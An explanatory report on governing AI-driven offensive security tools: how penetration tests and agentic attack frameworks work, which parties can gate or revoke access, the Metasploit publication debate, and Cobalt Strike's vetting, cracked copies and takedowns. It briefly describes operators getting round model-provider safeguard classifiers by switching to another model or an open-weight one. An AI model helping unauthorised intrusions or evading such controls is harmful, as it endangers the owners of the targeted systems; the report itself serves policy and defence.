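# Governing AI-powered attack tools sold in security products

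## What AI attack tools in security products do, and who can control them

AI-powered attack tools are programs in which an AI model looks for weaknesses in a computer system and tries to break in through them. Security companies sell these tools, and some programmers give them away, so that organisations can attack their own networks and fix what they find. Criminals and state hackers use the same or similar software. The tools are called dual-use because the same code serves authorised testing and criminal intrusion equally well. Testing is authorised only if the target's owner agreed to it, and nobody can tell that from the code. Attempts to govern these tools therefore rely largely on checking who is asking for access and whose system they want to attack, and on deciding what happens to their access if they lied.

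### A penetration test, in order

In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

Before anyone touches the target, the client's management approves the test in writing, and the client and the testers agree on the rules and goals. Under the UK government's guide *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a public body must also get explicit consent from any outside supplier whose software it wants to include. Its agreement with the testers should require them to stop at once if they disrupt the service.

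The next step is to set the scope, the written list of systems the test may touch and actions it may take. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, an industry guide, calls scope arguably one of the most important parts of a test and one of the most overlooked. NIST advises testers who receive a list of internet addresses to confirm, before they begin, that the addresses belong to the client. A mistyped address could send the attack to a stranger.

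The testers then begin reconnaissance. They collect public information, scan the network to learn which machines respond and what software they run, and compare the results with databases of known flaws. Next they try to get in using the flaws they found. This step, called exploitation, distinguishes a penetration test from a scan because it proves that a flaw exists, rather than reporting that it may. A first success seldom gives full control, but it usually exposes more of the network, so the testers return to reconnaissance from their new position and repeat the process. Testing can break systems, and experienced testers can reduce that risk but never remove it. At the end, they write a report that describes the flaws, rates the danger of each and explains how to fix them.

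Without permission, the same break-in is a crime. Under the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act* (1990), a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years, and more for those who do damage or plan a further crime. Access is unauthorised when the person has no right to control it and no consent from anyone who does. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, adds that carelessness about permission is not enough for this offence, because the defendant must have known the access was unauthorised. It also cites a House of Lords ruling that an employee who exceeds her authority is guilty only if the employer had clearly defined its limits. By the same reasoning, a vague scope protects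 nobody, and a tester who knowingly exceeds a clear one no longer has the consent that made the work legal.

Acting in good faith does not remove the need for consent. Security researchers have asked for a legal defence for good-faith work, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in May 2026 that the policy adviser Jen Ellis called the British government's reform proposal "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

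### From exploits to AI agents

An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a specific software flaw. An exploit framework packages many exploits so that an operator can select and run them. Command-and-control software, such as the commercial product Cobalt Strike, lets an operator direct machines that have already been broken into. In the traditional form of all of these, a person decides what to do next.

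A language model alone only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and permission to use them. An agentic offensive framework is a harness built for attack work, in which AI agents plan and carry out the steps. One example is ARTEX, which attackers began using in 2026. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an article by Justin Elze published by the American security-testing company TrustedSec, describes a cycle in which the model selects an action, the framework executes it, and the result becomes the input for the next choice.

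Elze finds very little new in the resulting network traffic, since the agents mostly run scanning programs that testers have used for years. What is new is how the agents follow up on the results. Attackers have long preferred flaws in widely used products, because one exploit then works against thousands of targets. A single company's home-made application might have many flaws, but finding them took hours of skilled work, and the result was hard to reuse. Many such applications have never had sustained testing, and their owners were safe mainly because attackers didn't bother with them. "Limited attacker attention was never a control," Elze writes. An agent can examine these applications with much less skilled human work. It can also waste a great deal of computing on a false lead, and its many attempts give defenders more to notice.

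### Four parts of capability

What such a system can achieve depends on the model, the harness, the tools, and the access granted in deployment. According to TrustedSec, the model supplies the reasoning, the framework supplies tools, memory and permissions, and the deployment supplies the actual access. Changing any of these can change the result, so the framework's name alone is not much of a guide to what a particular run can do. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US government contractor Booz Allen, gives a similar formula, "model + harness + tools + autonomy", and warns that testing models in isolation understates the risk. Autonomy can be read here as a harness setting that determines how far the system may go before a person must approve, which makes this list closer to TrustedSec's than it first appears.

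Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range, a practice network for attacks, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. On the same day, Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, described a review of 111 studies in which testing agents lost track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. A review of published studies trails the newest models, which may explain part of the contrast. But a harness can also keep track of earlier steps, so a better harness could help a model that fails on its own.

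Tools and access matter just as much. A model without a scanner or a browser can only suggest what someone else might try. NIST distinguishes tests that start outside the network, with little more than a list of addresses, from tests that start inside it with an ordinary employee's account. The same agent can get much further when it starts inside.

These systems are hard to restrict because operators can replace either the model or the framework. An operator turned away by one model provider can connect another model to the same framework, possibly an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's oversight. An operator who loses access to a framework can use the same model with a different one.

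### Five parties who can impose a control

Control is divided among parties who each see a different portion of the activity.

| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse | Whether it can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to models on its own servers, and the accounts that send them | An account, a sensitive capability or a single request | Yes on its own servers; no once someone has downloaded the model |
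| Tool vendor | The buyer; also the targets and actions, if the tool runs on the vendor's servers | A sale, a target or an action outside the scope | Yes for an online service; less reliably for software on the customer's machines |
| Code host or marketplace | The published project and the account behind it, but not the attacks | To carry the project | It can delete the page, but not copies that people already hold |
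| Operator of servers and networks | Traffic and its source; a hosting company also sees who rents the server | A connection or a rental | Yes, though the attacker can move elsewhere |
| State | What victims and companies report, and what investigators obtain by legal powers | An export licence, where the law requires one | Through courts, seizures and orders, usually after the harm |

A model provider can run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those judged dangerous. But the provider has little context beyond the text. A hired tester and a criminal may send the same request, and neither request would include the system owner's signed permission. If the provider judges by the text alone, it must refuse honest testers or help some criminals, so the alternative is to find out who the user is.

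Tool vendors are better placed than code hosts to do customer vetting, which means checking who a buyer is and why they want the tool before selling it, because they deal with buyers directly. A code host usually doesn't ask these questions of people who download a project. Its main power is to delete the project, but this doesn't remove forks, which are independent copies of a public code project.

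Operators of servers and networks can act on traffic without knowing which model or framework produced it. Elze thinks many of them have stopped doing so. Security teams once blocked sources that scanned them repeatedly, but came to treat the scanning as background noise, partly because programmes that pay outside researchers to find flaws made it normal. He wants owners to publish which systems permit automated testing, at what rate, and who can approve exceptions. He concedes that blocking has drawbacks, because addresses change and innocent users may share them. But it suits this threat, because an attack that relies on a large number of attempts is less effective when each one takes more effort.

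The UK can prosecute suppliers of attack tools as well as intruders. It is an offence to supply a program with the intention that someone use it for computer crime, or in the belief that such use is likely. Because the statute doesn't define "likely", the Crown Prosecution Service directs prosecutors to consider the tool's functions and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, such as whether the supplier restricted it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Prosecutors also consider whether the tool has wide legitimate use and is sold through legitimate channels. Suspicion that a tool might be misused is not enough to convict its supplier, and possession alone is not an offence. Vetting customers therefore gives a vendor some legal protection, while a programmer who publishes a tool openly has to rely on its legitimate uses.

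Controls also differ in when they apply. Gating is any check a person must pass before getting access to a capability. Licensing attaches conditions to a permission, either in a vendor's contract or in a government's export approval. Monitoring means watching what people do once they have access. It matters most when it can lead to revocation, the withdrawal of that access.

Suppose a bank orders an AI-run test of its own website, and a fraudster places the same order in the bank's name.

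1. The tool vendor has the first chance, through gating. It can call the bank on a published number and check that the person ordering the test controls the website. The real order passes and the false one should fail.
2. Turned away, the fraudster looks for a free framework. The code host can refuse to carry it. If the project is there, its licence may forbid attacks without consent, but that condition will hardly deter someone who is already committing fraud.
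3. The framework needs a model. A provider can gate its strongest attack capabilities behind an identity check, monitor the requests, and close the account. An open-weight model on the fraudster's own computer removes this chance.
4. The attack then reaches the bank's network. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* suggests that an organisation mark its testers' addresses as trusted, so that staff do not mistake them for intruders. Heavy probing from any other address is then a reason to block. This works less well when the bank is testing its staff's reactions and has deliberately left the testers off the list.
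5. The state may have had an earlier opportunity, if the tool needed an export licence. Otherwise it can investigate and prosecute, most likely after the break-in.

The state sometimes takes part in real tests of banks from the start. In the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the participants are the regulator, a control group inside the bank, a company that supplies intelligence about likely attackers, and the testing company, and an impostor would have a hard time inventing all of them.

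### How far AI has entered paid testing

Threat-led penetration testing imitates the attackers most likely to target a particular organisation. CREST, a body that accredits security-testing companies, surveyed 26 providers of this testing and held two industry roundtables, with a focus on financial services. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that 81% of the providers use AI beyond experiments. The providers came from ten countries, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查：全數業者仍嚴禁完全自動化* (2026).

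AI is used mostly for tasks other than the break-in itself, most often reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about who may execute an attack lets AI carry out testing activities autonomously, but one commercial provider does. About 62% of respondents think autonomous actions require the client's explicit approval, and 92% think sending client data to an outside AI service does.

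The survey covered 26 firms, so one answer shifts a percentage by almost four points, and the finding on autonomy is based on fewer than half of them. CREST also has an interest in the subject because it runs an accreditation for AI-enabled testing, which admitted its first ten providers in September, as Poireault (2026) reported in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. Still, an earlier and broader CREST survey is consistent with its findings. According to Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, 69% of the 62 providers surveyed in 19 countries used AI in penetration testing, mainly general-purpose chatbots to draft reports and to summarise and analyse data. Specialist AI testing platforms were less common. One participant at a CREST roundtable in Abu Dhabi said that they themselves were "the AI guard rail".

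Pogorelec notes that waiting for human approval can slow a simulated attack and so distort measurements of how well an organisation detects and responds to a real one. CREST recommends that testers record such changes to the test conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions.

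## Metasploit and the dispute over publishing attack tools

Metasploit, a free exploit framework, is the best-known attack tool that anyone can download without telling its makers who they are or what they intend to attack. Security professionals have argued for years over whether publishing such tools does more good than harm. The same question arises over AI attack tools, because programmers publish some of those for free too.

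### From a free project to a paid edition

HD Moore, an American security researcher, released Metasploit in 2003. An exploit gets an attacker into a system, and a second piece of code, the payload, then does something there, such as giving the attacker a command line. Metasploit keeps the two separate, so an operator can pair an exploit with whichever payload suits the job. Testers and intruders can both write a new exploit without also writing a payload, and they can use other people's exploits with less understanding of how they work.

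The US security company Rapid7 bought the project in October 2009, and Moore became its chief security officer while staying on as Metasploit's chief architect. In Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009), he wrote that the company had committed to keeping the code open and had no plans to change the licence or the way volunteers developed it. Gray reported in *H D Moore sells Metasploit* that Moore called the deal "more of a buy in than a sell out". Rapid7 was to fund five full-time developers.

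The code stayed open. The free edition, the Metasploit Framework, had its latest release in November 2026 and contains more than 2,000 exploits. Outsiders can submit new ones, and a team of Rapid7 employees and senior volunteers reviews each submission, but the team has no way to check who will later run the code.

Rapid7 added a paid edition, Metasploit Pro, in October 2010. It offers guided set-up for common tasks, simulated phishing campaigns, web application tests, a connection to Rapid7's vulnerability scanner, and payloads that change their form to get past antivirus software. A consultant who runs tests every week might well pay for these features. But Pro relies on the Framework's exploits, so a criminal who can't buy it loses little beyond convenience and some help with evasion.

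From April 2015, because of export rules, people outside the United States and Canada had to request a licence for Pro and give details of themselves or their organisation, and Rapid7 reviewed each request before granting it. The Framework needed no such request, because export rules generally exempt published code. A criminal who was refused Pro could therefore still use the Framework.

### The argument of 2019 and 2020

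The dispute intensified in 2019, when Andrew Thompson, who worked at the incident-response company Mandiant, published a post against the unrestricted release of what the industry calls offensive security tools. Thompson accepted that testers need such tools, but he thought putting them on the open internet did more harm than good. He pointed to Mandiant's records of real break-ins, as daniel-infosec recounts in *Adding to the Dialogue*.

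Richard Bejtlich, a security strategist who had once worked at Mandiant, argued in *Security community tools help intruders* that defenders had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive, while researchers who published attack tools were paying the intruders' development costs. He also worried that publishing the equivalent of a first-rate tool lets even the least skilled criminal use it against anybody. Only a few groups can build such tools themselves, and those groups attack a limited number of victims. Once everyone has the same tool, finding it on a victim's network no longer helps to identify the attacker.

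The usual reply is that attackers will get their tools anyway. In *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, Miessler quotes the researcher Amit Serper, who argued that without Empire, a free command-and-control framework, state hackers would build their own unknown tools. That might be worse for defenders, who can at least study Empire. daniel-infosec considered this the most valid objection to Thompson and agreed that criminals would write their own tools, but argued that this would take money and time they now spend elsewhere.

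*Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a direct reply to Thompson, puts more weight on what defenders gain. Organisations use the free tools to find their own weak points, and any barrier to access most hurts those with the least money. Security companies also study the popular tools and learn to detect them, so an attacker who saves effort by using one is more likely to get caught. Much of this assumes that defenders have time to spare. Bejtlich cited a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 35% of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer had no cybersecurity staff. Such organisations may still benefit from better antivirus software, but they have nobody to test their own systems.

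Publication can also force a manufacturer to act. The notes to a podcast episode, *Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), include the complaint that vendors "do not change until something is publicly released". The best example is Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers. In *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, scriptjunkie (2019) credits it with prompting Microsoft to build Credential Guard, which defends against that whole class of theft and so does much more than a fix for one flaw would have. Bejtlich accepted that publication improves security in the long run, but maintained that it does harm in the meantime.

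The reply to Thompson also argues that keeping tools secret doesn't work. The US National Security Agency kept its exploits secret, but a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole and published them. The reply counts this as a gain for defenders because the flaws then got fixed. But Microsoft released its patch for the EternalBlue exploit in March 2017, before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't yet installed the patch. The leak shows that secrecy can fail, but it is weak evidence for publishing attack tools.

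Critics of publication also disagreed about what to do. Bejtlich saw no point in asking researchers to keep their tools private, and wanted them to publish advice on detection and defence alongside each one. The security company SpecterOps had already adopted that practice for its offensive research, according to its *A Push Toward Transparency* (2018). daniel-infosec wanted to go further and treat some tools like prescription medicines, available only to people who had shown the skill and ethics to handle them. scriptjunkie objected that if most professional testers and security teams qualify for access, criminals and state hackers will inevitably get it too, and the rule will restrict only defenders. Miessler favoured publishing tools that potential victims can learn from, and was open to controls on the rest.

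### Attack code in real malware

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli company Intezer, tried to bring data to the dispute. *The OST map* describes how he compiled open-source attack projects with many different settings to generate the code patterns they could leave behind, then searched millions of malware samples for matches. The search covered 80 projects, and Litvak added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports, according to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020). Matching compiled code catches borrowing that nobody had reported, because compiled code is harder to disguise than the names and messages inside a program.

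Litvak found published code in the tools of attackers at every level, from people who pasted in code they barely understood to state groups. Remote-access tools and libraries for running code in a computer's memory were the most common. Some of his findings support Bejtlich. Criminal groups have less money than state groups, and Litvak thought this gave them a strong motive to borrow code. Turla, a state-linked group, had used Metasploit for two years to gain its first foothold, because if the attempt failed, defenders would find only a generic tool that anyone could have used. Another finding supports the publishers, since Intezer discovered tools of the Lazarus group that almost no antivirus product had detected by searching for one borrowed library.

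A match is good evidence that an attacker borrowed the code, but it doesn't show whether the same attack would have happened without it. Litvak also had no comparable count of the intrusions that testing with these tools prevented. He doubted the value of publishing complete remote-control tools, but said the full picture was missing. TechRadar reported in *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* that the intelligence company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers controlling malware during 2020, and that Cobalt Strike and Metasploit were the most popular choices for running them. Similarly, this count shows that the tools are popular with attackers, but not what those attackers would otherwise have used.

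### Do attacks rise after publication?

A better test is to track attacks on particular flaws over time. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) followed 75,807 catalogued flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, about 4%. The median time to publication was two days, so for half of those flaws, defenders had at most two days before anyone could download working code. The mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits came very late. The study did not measure attacks, so it can't show whether they increased after exploits were published.

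In *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2012) compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Their later journal article, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), also found that full disclosure sped up attacks. These results bear only indirectly on Metasploit, because a full description of a flaw is not a program that exploits it. The flaws that people choose to disclose in full may also differ in kind from the others.

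The largest data set comes from Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute, which did the analysis. Their first study, *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), covered 473 exploited flaws and found that attackers gained 47 days on average when exploit code came out before the patch. The follow-up, *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, used almost 60,000 flaws catalogued from 2017 to 2020, patching records from nearly 500 organisations, and detections of attacks, many of them from the security company Fortinet. It put the average gain at 98 days. Both numbers depend on the length of the study, because the gap between the attack and patching curves keeps widening.

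Cyentia then tested three explanations for the earlier attacks.

1. Early exploit code might push organisations to patch sooner, which would help defenders. The data went the other way. Organisations took 63 days on average to fix flaws whose exploits came first, and 53 days when the patch came first.
2. The attacks might only look earlier, because public code helps security companies write detection rules sooner. Those rules in fact tended to arrive later when the exploit preceded the patch. Less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on the first day that a rule was in use, so there was little sign of a hidden backlog of attacks waiting for someone to notice them.
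3. The code might help attackers to start sooner. Cyentia could not reject this one.

The study also compared flaws with and without public exploit code, regardless of patch date. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code drew almost 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine, the ratio was nearly 30.

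These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of publishing. A flaw in a widely used program attracts both researchers and criminals, so it would draw more attacks than a flaw in an obscure program even if nobody published anything. In some cases, researchers may write an exploit because attacks have already begun. Public code also makes an attack easier to recognise, so the sensors may have missed more of the attacks that used private code. Kenna said it had ruled out all other explanations for the 98 days, but it had ruled out only two.

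The study's basic percentages partly support each side. Exploit code was public for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers exploited a fifth of the flaws with public code and less than 3% of the rest. Yet nearly two thirds of the flaws they exploited had no known public code, as Serper's argument would predict. Kenna concluded that publishing exploits at all probably helps attackers more than defenders. Its evidence on timing better supports its narrower recommendation that exploits be released only after a patch is available and organisations have had some time to install it.

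None of this work separates a Metasploit module from a rough demonstration that only an expert could get running. Kenna counted both as exploit code. If ease of use draws in unskilled attackers, the average effect of all exploit code may understate the effect of a module. Rapid7 could measure a module's effect by delaying a random selection of modules by a few weeks, then comparing attacks on those flaws with attacks on flaws whose modules were released on time.

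The data also predate AI models that can turn a written description into working code. Patrick Fussell, who leads attack simulation at IBM, argues in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that defenders used to gain time because making a published technique work took labour, and that AI is shortening this delay. He had long thought that the benefits of sharing among professionals usually outweighed the harm. He now expects the most advanced work to move into private groups, which would hurt newcomers and the security companies that relied on public research. If he is right, withholding the finished exploit achieves less than it used to, since a description may be almost as useful to an attacker.

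### Laws against hacking tools

Some governments have tried to regulate toolmakers through criminal law. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* notes that Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires members to outlaw making and distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime. That wording is hard to apply to a dual-use tool like Metasploit, and Britain and Germany dealt with the problem in different ways.

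The British offence, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, depends on what the accused person intended or believed. Making or adapting a tool is a crime only if the maker intends it to be used for computer crime, and obtaining one also requires criminal intent. Supplying a tool, however, is a crime even if the supplier only believes that criminal use is likely. The publisher of a popular free tool can be nearly certain that some stranger will misuse it, so the offence, read literally, might cover that publisher. In practice, whether such a publisher is prosecuted depends largely on how prosecutors apply their guidance.

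Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since 2007, punishes people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. German security testers feared that this covered their everyday software. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court read the law narrowly and dismissed complaints from people who used such programs. The court reasoned that being suitable for crime is not enough for a program to be covered, and that someone must have developed or altered it with criminal use in mind. Even a tester who obtains malware to check a client's defences commits no offence, because the tester is not preparing a crime.

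Under the German reading, Metasploit's publisher is safe even if it expects misuse, while a criminal's modified version may be illegal. A publisher in Britain has to rely more on prosecutors' judgement. Neither law has much restricted what researchers acting in good faith publish. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering*, from about 2014, reported that no security researcher was known to have been prosecuted under the laws on hacking tools.

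### GitHub's rule on exploit code

GitHub is a website where programmers publish and share code, including the Metasploit Framework. In March 2021, while attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers through flaws Microsoft had just patched, a researcher known as Jang published a working exploit on GitHub. GitHub removed it and told him it violated the site's acceptable use policies. Researchers accused GitHub, which Microsoft owns, of policing legitimate work because it affected a Microsoft product, according to Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021).

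In April GitHub published a draft of clearer rules and invited comments until the start of June. Its security chief, Mike Hanley, distinguished "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code in support of security research", SecurityWeek reported, but many researchers disliked the proposed wording. GitHub went further to reassure them in the final version, saying it would explicitly permit dual-use tools and assume that the people who publish them mean well, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (2021). It would still forbid using its site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as lost data or services knocked offline.

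The policy also covers legitimate projects that attackers widely abuse. Techzine reported that GitHub may put such content behind a login as a last resort, and may remove it if no lesser restriction is possible. GitHub tells the project's owners what it has done, and they can appeal.

GitHub might still have removed Jang's exploit under the new rule, because attacks on Exchange were widespread and GitHub could have argued that the code was contributing to them. But Jang would have had a published standard to cite and a way to contest the decision. The rule works best when an attack depends on GitHub, for example when malware fetches its next component from a GitHub page, because removing the page then interrupts the attack. Removing an exploit does not stop an intruder who has already downloaded it and runs it from a rented server.

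## Cobalt Strike: customer vetting, cracked copies and takedowns

Cobalt Strike is a commercial attack tool whose maker checks every buyer, yet criminals have used it for years. Some critics of Metasploit wanted attack tools given only to people who had earned trust, and Cobalt Strike's history is a test of that approach. The program dates from 2012, and the American company Fortra, then called HelpSystems, bought it in 2020.

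### What it does and why criminals wanted it

Testers use Cobalt Strike after the first break-in. They place a small program called a beacon on a machine in the client's network, and the beacon connects to a server they control. Through it they can study the machine, try to gain more privileges and move on to other machines. The client's security team can then practise against something close to a real intruder. Fortra, the vendor, writes in its compliance statement that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates".

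Real intruders find Cobalt Strike as useful as security testers do. A ransomware gang usually has to spread through a network before it locks the victim's files, and Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes gangs using Cobalt Strike to do this faster. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributes the tool's popularity to its ease of use, its range of functions, and how hard it is for defenders to detect and remove. Because so many attackers already know the program, a gang's new recruits probably need little training.

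### Fortra's checks on buyers

Fortra vets every order and trial request. Its staff look for signs of deception and assess the risk, considering where the applicant is and whether they have a plausible use for the product. This should stop a criminal with an unconvincing story, but it is less effective against someone who owns a real security business or a good imitation of one.

If the applicant is abroad, Fortra also checks the name against US government lists of prohibited parties, which include people under sanctions for cyberattacks. It reports every foreign sale and trial to the government because US export rules cover the product. Name checks only stop people who apply under a listed name, and few people on the lists are likely to do that.

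Fortra lets only approved applicants download Cobalt Strike. They must accept terms that require ethical use, and some must also sign a statement of permitted uses. Signing won't stop a criminal, but it gives Fortra clear grounds to act against a customer who breaks the terms.

The other controls are in the software. Fortra weakens the trial version's ability to evade defences, so an applicant who lies to get a trial receives a tool that antivirus programs are more likely to catch. The full version adds a customer identifier, or watermark, to the files it generates. Investigators who find one of those files on a victim's network can use the identifier to trace the licence. This gives customers a reason not to lend out their copy, although it can't prevent an attack.

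Cobalt Strike customers need a valid licence key to download new versions, so a thief with an old copy can't update it, and antivirus companies have had more time to study that version. Fortra has added further licensing controls since it bought the product, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*, and Microsoft credits Fortra with blocking the methods that criminals used to crack earlier versions. These measures don't affect copies that have already been stolen.

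### How the tool escaped

Criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike and altered them to run without a licence, making what the industry calls cracked copies. Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors* quotes a statement that these thefts happen "in rare circumstances", but people can copy a single stolen version any number of times. Cobalt Strike's source code has also leaked, and Recorded Future counts its long availability among the reasons for the tool's popularity.

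The ransomware gang Conti bought a licence instead. The journalist Brian Krebs described the purchase on his site, Krebs on Security (2022), using almost two years of the gang's internal chats that a Ukrainian researcher had leaked that February. Conti spent several months and $60,000 on it. About half the money paid for the licence, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang. Because Fortra was screening a real company, there may have been few warning signs.

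The vetting doubled Conti's price, but the whole purchase still cost only about 0.03% of the gang's revenue that year, which the analysis firm Chainalysis estimates was at least $180 million. It is more important that Conti paid at all when cracked copies were in circulation. The gang apparently thought a current, working licence was worth the money, which suggests that the controls made stolen copies less useful.

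Microsoft saw ransomware operators use cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to deploy Conti and LockBit. It also saw hackers acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use them, though it did not name the agencies behind the hackers. The UK's National Crime Agency says cracked copies also appeared in investigations into the Ryuk ransomware and the Trickbot malware.

Attackers used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike against the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's public health service. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) recounts that the US health department warned hospitals about criminal and state-backed use in November 2021. Microsoft links more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations, in more than 19 countries, to ransomware families associated with cracked copies. This doesn't establish that the attackers used Cobalt Strike every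 time, though news reports often say it featured in 68 attacks.

### Brute Ratel, a second vetted product

Brute Ratel C4 went on sale in December 2020 as a rival to Cobalt Strike, and its developer, Chetan Nayak, also vetted his buyers. He designed it to evade antivirus software and the monitoring programs that companies install on their computers, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Ratel C4* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods.

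Criminals were using Brute Ratel well before any leak. Security Affairs reported that the security company Sophos found it in a July 2022 incident involving the BlackCat ransomware gang, which had also used Cobalt Strike. Some attackers set up sham American companies to pass the licence check, according to the security training institute SANS. Brute Ratel's developer, Chetan Nayak, could revoke those licences once he learned of the misuse, so he could still correct vetting mistakes at this stage.

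On 13 September 2022, somebody uploaded a working copy of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware and shares them with security researchers. A Russian-speaking group then removed the licence check, and the altered version spread through criminal forums. Nayak, Brute Ratel's developer, accused the security company MdSec of leaking the original. BushidoToken (2022) called that accusation unfounded and disproven in *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground*.

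Revocation had worked only because the program checked for a valid licence, and customers could tamper with that check because it ran on their own computers. Nayak changed the licensing system to make later versions harder to crack. KPMG's *Black Basta ransomware now deploys Brute Ratel C4* (2022) warned that by 19 October attackers associated with the Black Basta ransomware were deploying Brute Ratel, but it doesn't establish that they had the cracked version. In 2025 researchers forecast that AI attack tools would also end up in attackers' hands, as Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel had.

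### The court order of March 2023

Fortra first tried to remove cracked copies one at a time. It worked with social media and file-sharing sites, and by 2023 it had sent hundreds of copyright notices and other legal demands, according to Information Security Buzz. These could get download pages removed, but they did less about servers that criminals were already using to control victims' machines.

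Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share warnings about attacks, then sued 16 unnamed defendants. SecurityWeek's *Technical, Legal Action Taken to Prevent Abuse of Cobalt Strike, Microsoft Software* reported that the complaint links them to Conti, LockBit, BlackCat, the Evil Corp crime group, and brokers who sell access to networks they have broken into. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed the three organisations to seize domain names and to notify internet providers and national response teams, who would help take the servers offline. An infected computer that can't reach its server no longer receives the attacker's instructions.

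The plaintiffs claimed, among other things, that the criminals had infringed copyright by altering and abusing Fortra's and Microsoft's code. Technology companies more often rely on trademark law in these suits. Lawfare found trademark claims in virtually every case that Microsoft, Google and Meta had brought since 2010, and racketeering claims in a smaller number. Trademark law is useful when a criminal imitates a company's login page, while copyright law is useful against stolen programs because copying and altering them without permission is itself an infringement, whatever the copy is later used for. Copyright law is much less useful to the makers of free tools, whose licences generally let anyone copy and change the code.

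Microsoft said from the start that one round of takedowns would not be enough, since it expected the criminals to rebuild. Its 2026 list of cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, describes the campaign as continuing. An automated programme and a court-monitored one identify and disrupt new servers as they appear.

### The police operation of June 2024

The National Crime Agency led a three-year investigation, Operation Morpheus, that ended in a week of action from 24 to 28 June 2024. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated the police forces from six other countries that took part. Security companies and non-profit groups scanned the internet for suspicious servers. The investigators identified 690 addresses running unlicensed Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of those addresses were offline by the end of the week.

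The police took down some servers directly. For others, they or their private partners told the hosting provider what it appeared to be hosting and relied on it to act. The 86% success rate suggests that most providers will remove a server when the police report it. But the 593 servers taken down were a small part of the total. The British security company Bridewell tracked more than 6,000 Cobalt Strike servers during 2024, some of which presumably belonged to licensed testers.

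### What the 80% figure measures

In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years of work. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains and redirected their traffic away from the criminals. The average time from detecting a server to taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

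Fortra measured the 80% itself and has an interest in a good result. Its announcement doesn't give the number of copies at the start or the end, or define "copy", which could cover files offered for download as well as servers in operation. ITPro reported that the figure refers to copies observed daily, which sounds more like servers.

If so, faster takedowns could explain much of the fall. Suppose attackers start 100 servers every week and each stays online for five weeks. An observer would see about 500 at any time. If defenders cut each server's life to one week, the observer would see about 100, a fall of 80%, even though attackers were starting as many servers as before. Fortra hasn't said how long servers used to last, so outsiders can't work out how much of the fall came from faster takedowns. Faster takedowns would still help victims, because attackers would have less time to use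 each server.

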